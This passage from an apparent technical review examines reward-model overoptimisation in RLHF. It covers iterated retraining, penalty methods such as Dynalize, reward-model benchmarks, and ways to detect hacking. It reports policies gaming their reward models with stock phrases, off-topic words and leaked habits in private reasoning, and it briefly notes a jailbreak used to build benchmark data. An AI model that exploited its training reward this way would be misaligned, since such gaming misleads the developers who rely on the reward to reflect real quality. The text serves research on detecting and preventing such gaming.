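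For a language model, the natural reference would be the supervised starting policy, and each pair would contain one response from it and one from the current policy. The reward model could again learn to tell the two sources apart by style, so the current policy's response should be the preferred one in some pairs.

### Repeating the whole cycle

A developer who repeats the full cycle has to decide whether to keep the old pairs and whether to keep the old policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested both choices over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They ran nearly every setup with eight random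 seeds.

To isolate the effect of the data, they restarted the policy from its supervised starting point every time. They then compared three ways of using the pairs:

| Pairs used in round four | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from all rounds | 4,000 | Highest gold reward |
| A sample from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| The latest round only | 1,000 | Clearly better than a single round of RLHF |

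In the first round, gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By round four, it stayed positive at these distances with all three datasets. The last row of the table is evidence that fresh pairs in particular helped, because the reward model in that row had no more data than in round one.

Pooling adds both variety and quantity, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects because no run used 4,000 pairs from the starting policy alone. The first round was also a weak baseline, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Still, sampling 1,000 pairs from all the rounds gave little advantage over using the latest 1,000, which suggests that most of the benefit of pooling came from having more pairs.

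Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models instead of the data, by averaging their scores or their parameters. With the small reward models, neither method did better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest one did almost as well as pooling the pairs.

The starting policy mattered just as much. Restarting each round from the supervised policy was the most reliable. When each round continued from the last policy, over-optimisation carried over, and average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds even though the reward model had been updated. Starting from a blend of the last policy's parameters and its own starting parameters gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover. A heavily optimised policy produces less varied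 responses, so reinforcement learning has fewer good ones to reinforce.

Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, continued from the latest policy and did well. This probably worked because their much stronger KL penalty gave the policies less chance to go wrong between retrainings. Continuing from an existing policy saves computation, but starting from a checkpoint taken before quality begins to fall is safer. Finding that checkpoint requires a measure of quality other than the reward model.

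Gains became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds also predicts diminishing gains, although it assumes that each round continues from the previous one. In every round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy was far enough from the responses in the pairs.

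### Retraining on the behaviours that a policy exploited

A developer who knows exactly which habits a policy used to raise its score can target them with new pairs. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried this with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, but the policy still hacked the retrained reward model.

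They first trained the policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In clinical counselling, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, and the reward model had been trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model had been trained on human preferences between stories. They used a separate benchmark for each task as a proxy for true quality. MindEval simulates whole counselling conversations and rates them from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100.

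| Training reward | MindEval, peak | MindEval, steps 150–200 | Writing, peak | Writing, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Reward model with running penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, its score kept rising while both benchmarks fell. Two other judges found the same decline in the same counselling conversations. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum behind the story prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

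The second row of the table comes from Dynalize, a method in which a language model writes penalties for such habits during training. It found 20 in counselling, including stacked questions, long restatements of what the patient had just written, and unrequested explanations of why a technique works. Baldo and colleagues then used the list to build pairs:

1. Take the responses that the policy wrote during training, with at least eight for each prompt.
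2. As the chosen response, use one that triggers no penalty and scores above the 75th percentile on the original reward model.
3. As the rejected response, use one to the same prompt that triggers at least one penalty.
4. Add the roughly 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so and train a new reward model.

Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. During training against the new reward model, the policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

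Baldo and colleagues call the 15 penalties from the new run "mostly different" from the first 20, and so conclude that the policy found other ways to exploit the reward model. Their lists only partly support this. At least six of the 15 describe old habits: restating the patient's words (two penalties), stacking questions (two), offering a menu of answers with a question (one), and giving unrequested explanations (one). A few responses can be enough to add a penalty to the list, so its return doesn't prove that the habit was as common as before. But the retraining did not remove all the habits it targeted.

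Other penalties were new, such as one for replies as short as "Night." Most of the first 20 penalties were for wordiness, so the chosen responses in the added pairs were probably shorter, and the new reward model may have learned to overrate brevity. Bharadwaj and colleagues found similar over-correction when they put an unwanted feature only in rejected responses.

The way the pairs were chosen may explain why they had so little effect. Requiring a high score for the chosen response protects its quality, but it also selects pairs that the original reward model already orders correctly. If the rejected responses were spread evenly over the range of scores, the model would already be right on 87.5% of the new pairs. Correctly ordered pairs have small gradient weights, so training on them would change the model little. The procedure does nothing to favour the most useful pairs, in which the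 response with the bad habit scores higher. The filter also carries over any other bias in the original model, since that model's score helped to decide which responses counted as good.

The experiment is therefore evidence against one round of retraining on automatically labelled pairs. It does not show whether several rounds would work, or whether psychologists' judgements of the new responses would have taught the reward model more. Baldo and colleagues also do not report how the new reward model scored the penalised habits. Those scores would have shown whether it failed to learn the correction or learned it but had other weaknesses.

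Outside researchers can't easily check these possibilities because the counselling conversations are private patient data and the counselling reward model is proprietary. The writing task uses public prompts and a public reward model, but the retraining experiment covered only counselling.

### Penalties that change during training

Dynalize leaves the reward model as it is and subtracts penalties from its score. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits among those that scored above average for their prompt. It can add one penalty at a time, and only with examples from at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every response in training against the current list. The reward is

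$$r(x,y) - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties that } y \text{ triggers}.$$

Suppose one reply scores 2.0 but asks several questions at once and lectures the patient, while another scores 1.4 and does neither. Dynalize's penalties lower the first reward to 1.0 and leave the second at 1.4, so the order reverses at once. A preference pair made from the same two replies would only slightly influence a reward model trained on 45,000 pairs. Dynalize removes a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it, and can bring it back later.

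The penalties also helped with the retrained reward model, and in an experiment where the policy continued its own conversations for up to four replies. Without the penalties, the policy in that experiment also hacked the reward, even though the reward model could see the policy's earlier replies and might have penalised the repetition.

Part of the measured advantage may come from the choice of judge, because GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patient and scored both benchmarks. But on the same counselling conversations, the advantage was at least as large with the other two judges. About half of the gain on MindEval came from one of its five criteria, which covers natural and unrepetitive language and is close to what many of the penalties target. Scores on the other four also improved.

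Quality still declined slightly even with the penalties. By the last step, the MindEval score had fallen from its peak of 3.92 to 3.80, and the writing score from 62.1 to 60.5. Checking every response takes extra computation, and the policy could learn to exploit the checking model. The penalties also start late, because a habit has to appear in several responses before GLM 5.2 can detect it. For example, openings with "Okay" spread as quickly with Dynalize as without it until a penalty covered them.

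## Testing whether the pairs reduced reward hacking

The pairs that Baldo and colleagues added made their reward model very slightly more accurate on held-out comparisons, but the policy still hacked it. Measuring accuracy takes minutes, while a reinforcement-learning run can take days, so many studies of preference pairs measure only accuracy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) call a full training run the gold standard for judging a reward model, but too expensive to use routinely. Quicker tests are still useful for rejecting bad reward models, but they are much less reliable for choosing between decent ones.

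### Changing only the pairs

A fair test needs two sets of pairs that differ only in how the developer built them. Studies often change something else as well. Crome's training set, for instance, was about 3.5 times as large as the original one, so some of its advantage could come from quantity. A stricter comparison would go like this:

1. Fix the number of pairs, the source of the labels, the base model and the training settings. If the new method adds pairs, add the same number of ordinary pairs to the control set.
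2. Train several reward models on each set with different random seeds.
3. Measure accuracy on held-out pairs, including responses from the policy and from models that wrote none of the training data.
4. Run best-of-N selection with N rising from 1 to at least 64, and have an independent judge rate the selected responses.
5. Train the same policy against each reward model until independently measured quality has clearly peaked, and then continue.
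6. Compare the policies at equal KL divergence as well as after equal numbers of steps.

The reward models should also share the policy's lineage, because Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch can ruin PPO. *EnGRICH* (2026) is a good example of the controls in the fifth step. It compares four reward models using the same starting policy, prompts and settings, and its final evaluators were not used in training. But each run lasted only 100 training steps, which may be too short for hacking to appear.

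### A flaw that accuracy barely registers

Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses contain an invented citation, and that the reward model always scores those responses highest. In a test set of random pairs from this policy, about 2% of the pairs have exactly one flawed response. If the model would otherwise order 80% of these pairs correctly, its test-set accuracy falls by 1.6 points when the flawed response is always the worse one, but by only 0.6 points when it is the better one half the time.

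A test with 1,000 pairs can easily miss a difference of 0.6 points. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/1000}$, or about 1.3 points. Testing both reward models on the same pairs helps, but two separately trained models also disagree for unrelated reasons. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point. The test would need about 11,000 pairs for a 0.6-point difference to equal two standard errors.

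Best-of-N selection exposes the same flaw quickly. If each sample independently has a 1% chance of being flawed, at least one of N samples is flawed with probability $1-0.99^N$, and the reward model then selects a flawed response.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Prompts for which a flawed response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 92% |

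With 200 prompts and N = 64, about 95 of the selected responses would contain an invented citation, so a judge who checks citations would almost certainly notice the problem.

Rarer flaws may appear only in reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 selection on 500 prompts draws 32,000 samples, so if one response in a million has the flaw, there is only a 3% chance of seeing an example. But a policy that has learned to produce the flaw every time can be as little as $\log(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 13.8 nats, from its starting point, which is no further than the final policies of Stiennon and colleagues had moved. Training may take a long time to reinforce a flaw the policy almost never produces, but it can also reach that flaw gradually by first reinforcing milder, more common versions.

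A reward model that passes a best-of-64 test may still be hacked under PPO at the same KL divergence. More generally, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that distance from the starting policy alone cannot rank optimisation methods by their vulnerability to reward hacking.

Accuracy becomes useful again if the developer already knows the flaw. On 100 pairs in which exactly one response has the invented citation, the reward model's accuracy would be 50% or lower instead of 80%. A developer can create a known flaw to test for by planting an artefact in the training data, as in the RRM experiments.

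### How three benchmarks build their pairs

Public benchmarks apply this idea to faults that their designers expected. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled the original RewardBench from 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. In much of the ordinary chat section, the chosen response comes from a stronger model than the rejected one, such as GPT-4 Turbo versus a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. Chat Hard includes rejected responses that look good but answer a slightly different prompt. In the safety section, refusals are chosen over harmful answers, and helpful answers over unnecessary refusals. In the reasoning section, human-written solutions are chosen over a model's wrong solutions, and working code over code with a bug.

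In many of these pairs, a reward model can find the right answer by recognising who wrote it. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) mostly removed this clue by having GPT-4o write nearly all the responses, both preferred and rejected. For chat, they used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked the result. For mathematics and code, they sampled answers repeatedly and kept one right and one wrong. The clue remains in pairs with a harmful answer, because an uncensored Llama model wrote those answers.

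Each response has three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers the three in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, got 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, which is worse than guessing.

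RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, a reward model has to score one chosen response above three rejected ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Domain | Chosen response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate | Contain factual errors, some of them requested |
| Precise instructions | Meets a constraint that a program can check | Break the constraint |
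| Mathematics | Correct | Incorrect |
| Safety | Declines a request that it should decline | Comply with the request |
| Focus | Answers the prompt | Answer a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | Any of several correct answers | Incorrect answers |

The ties domain tests for the fault that Lian and colleagues tried to correct with tie pairs. A model asked to name a colour of the rainbow can correctly answer "red" or "green", but not "brown". Scores of 3.0 for "red", 2.5 for "green" and 1.0 for "brown" pass, because the gap between the right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the two right ones. Scores of 6.0, 2.5 and 1.0 put the answers in the same order but fail the second part of the test, and a policy trained on them would gain more reward by changing "green" to "red" than by changing "brown" to "green".

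### Which test pairs predict over-optimisation

RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results well but cannot rank decent reward models by their PPO results. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks. The factuality domain was the best single predictor of best-of-N results. The focus and ties domains were weaker predictors, partly because none of the practical tasks measured those skills. The mathematics domain predicted results on both mathematics and code.

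A reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how soon a policy will begin to exploit it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy differed in over-optimisation. The study also found that, with a fixed budget for test data, adding responses to each prompt gave more predictive results than adding prompts.

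Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of building test pairs. They first measured over-optimisation directly, by fitting the best-of-N curve from Gao and colleagues to both the true reward, $f$, and the proxy reward, $g$. With $x$ as the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ as the largest distance tested, their measure is

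$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

A $\gamma$ of zero means that the two curves coincide. To measure $\gamma$, Kim and colleagues used up to 1,024 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, which required more than 500,000 scores from each of 14 reward models. They then checked how much of the variation in $\gamma$ each kind of test explained. The table gives some of the results for one policy, with the correctness of the final answer as the true reward.

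| Chosen solutions | Rejected solutions | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before alignment training | 3% |
| GPT-4o's version of the human solution | One from GPT-4 before alignment training | 18% |
| GPT-4o's version of the human solution | One wrong GPT-4o solution in three styles | 21% |
| One GPT-4o solution in three styles | One wrong GPT-4o solution in three styles | 41% |
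| GPT-4o's version of the human solution | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 94% |

The first row is RewardBench's mathematics design, and the fourth is RM-Bench's. In RewardBench, human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well or badly because of length alone. Rewriting one solution in three styles produced much less variety than taking solutions from several models.

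The scoring rule also affected how well the tests predicted results. Counting a problem as correct only if every right solution outscored every wrong one predicted best-of-N results well, but the share of correctly ordered pairs predicted PPO results better. One test that explained close to 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ explained only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83%. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against designing a benchmark just to match $\gamma$. The PPO comparison used at most ten reward models per policy, so the difference between the two tests may be noise.

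The measure $\gamma$ is positive whenever the two curves differ, even if true quality never falls, so it does not distinguish ordinary inaccuracy from over-optimisation.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar writers

A held-out test usually has new prompts but responses from the same models as the training data. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, separate four settings:

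| Setting | Prompts | Models that wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | In the training data | In the training data |
| Prompt-disjoint | New | In the training data |
| Response-disjoint | In the training data | New |
| Mutual-disjoint | New | New |

They trained reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback examples, with responses from 17 models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold labels. On new prompts, an ordinary reward model's rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.705 with the gold rankings. This fell to 0.587 when the responses also came from four models outside the original 17. If there are no ties, the reward model ordered 85% of pairs the same way as ArmoRM in the first case and 79% in the second.

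Reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes, so the last two settings are closer to what a reward model faces during that training. An improvement that appears only in the first two settings may come from recognising the writing of familiar models.

Hong and colleagues improved results in all four settings by changing the loss instead of the pairs. They added a penalty on the square of the average score in each training batch. Their explanation, that this restrains extreme scores, is less convincing than the results, because the penalty as written depends only on the batch average, so large positive and negative scores can cancel out.

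The gains carried over to reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against two reward models, one with the penalty and one without. The gold score stopped improving halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalized one. In a second experiment, with 8-billion-parameter reward models and no gold model, the penalty made the policy's answers 40% shorter and raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7%.

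The RM-Bench average does not show this improvement. It was 70.1% without the penalty and 70.0% at the strongest penalty tested. But accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, while accuracy on the easy ones, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, fell from 88.4% to 81.9%. The reward model relied less on style, and the two changes cancelled out in the average.

### When an accurate reward model teaches poorly

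A reward model can also order every pair correctly and still work poorly for training. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Best-of-N selection still picks the best response because it uses only the order. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO depend on how far each score is from the average, so nearly equal scores give them little to learn from.

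In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance at the start of training. They put the reward models' scores on the same scale before comparing them, because multiplying all the scores by 10 would multiply the variance by 100.

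Their experiment is also a rare test in which only the pairs changed. They trained five reward models from the same base model and labeled the pairs with ArmoRM. The reward models differed in the share of prompts, from none to all, whose pairs were sampled from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The remaining prompts had UltraFeedback pairs. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

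| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

During policy training, the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, even training directly on ArmoRM's uncompressed scores raised it more slowly than training on one of the proxies. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The compressed model was built to separate accuracy from variance, so the negative correlation shouldn't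 be taken as a general rule.

Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where the proxies' true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback responses but badly on the policy's own responses tended to cause reward hacking. A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would have preferred the reward model trained without on-policy pairs.

A policy trained against a low-variance reward model changes slowly, so after 200 steps it may look less hacked simply because it is still close to the initial policy. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence from the initial policy removes much of this advantage.

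### Training the policy past its peak

*R-Align* (2026) shows why the final test has to involve a policy. It compares two language models that act as reward models and score similarly on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's average score collapsed across general tasks, science, code and instruction following.

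Which reward model appears better can depend on the length of the run. The table uses the reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues, with invented coefficients: $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ for ordinary pairs, and $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.4$ for improved pairs.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, ordinary pairs | Gold reward, improved pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
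| 9 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 16 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 1.28 |

The main benefit of the improved pairs is that quality falls later and more slowly, so a study should report the height of the peak, where it occurs, and how much quality falls afterwards. If the runs were measured only up to 4 nats, the improved pairs would seem to have made things slightly worse. Comparing only the best checkpoint of each run would give peaks of 1.36 and 1.40, which are almost the same.

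No fixed number of steps is always enough, because training speed depends on the learning rate, the KL penalty and the reward variance. *CE-RM* (2026) tests its reward model with 250 steps of GRPO, which is enough to show that the reward is useful. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, quality had already fallen by steps 150 to 200. If quality never falls in the control run, the experiment can't show that the new pairs prevented hacking.

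The clearest sign of hacking is a widening gap between the training reward and an independent measure, such as a held-out reward model's score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the size of this gap as the degree of over-optimisation. Other signs are visible in the responses themselves:

| Sign | What to track |
|---|---|
| A stock phrase spreads | Share of responses with each common opening or phrase |
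| Length changes sharply in either direction | Median length, and the shortest and longest tenth |
| Answers to different prompts become alike | Word overlap between responses to unrelated prompts |
| The policy moves without improving | KL divergence against independent quality |
| One feature earns points everywhere | Score with the feature present and with it removed |

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of the last sign, a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. None of these signs proves hacking on its own, since a policy's answers may become longer for good reasons, but a developer can use them to choose which responses to read.

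### A judge with the same blind spots

An independent measure is useful only if its errors differ from the reward model's. In the Adv-RM experiments, for example, the Llama judge missed most of the failures that people confirmed in a Llama-based reward model.

The judge should come from a different model family than both the reward model and the source of the labels, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. That sample has to be fairly large, because even with 400 comparisons the standard error of a win rate is 2.5 points, so a 55% win rate is only two standard errors from an even split.

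The check should also compare responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns that a judge's scores can agree well with the truth across a whole dataset but choose badly among candidates for one prompt. For example, a judge that gives high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones could agree well overall without being able to tell which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

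### Shorter is not always better

Many reward models overrate length, but shorter answers don't by themselves show that hacking has decreased, because a policy can shorten its answers by leaving out caveats or necessary steps. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a length penalty lowered accuracy on trivia questions and made the policy's stated confidence a worse guide to whether it was right. The proposed explanation is that the penalty removed hedging, which the reward model already scored lower, so the policy went from exploiting one bias to exploiting another. The experiment covered one dataset, one reward model and one policy, and did not test that explanation directly.

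A length-corrected win rate can't show on its own whether the pairs reduced reward hacking, because it can rise when a policy wins equally often with shorter answers. Shorter answers may be a real improvement, but a developer needs to know what the policy cut. Reporting the uncorrected win rate and average length too helps show whether the gain came from shorter answers. Judges can also compare answers of similar length from the two policies, and check separately for missing facts, lost caveats and errors.
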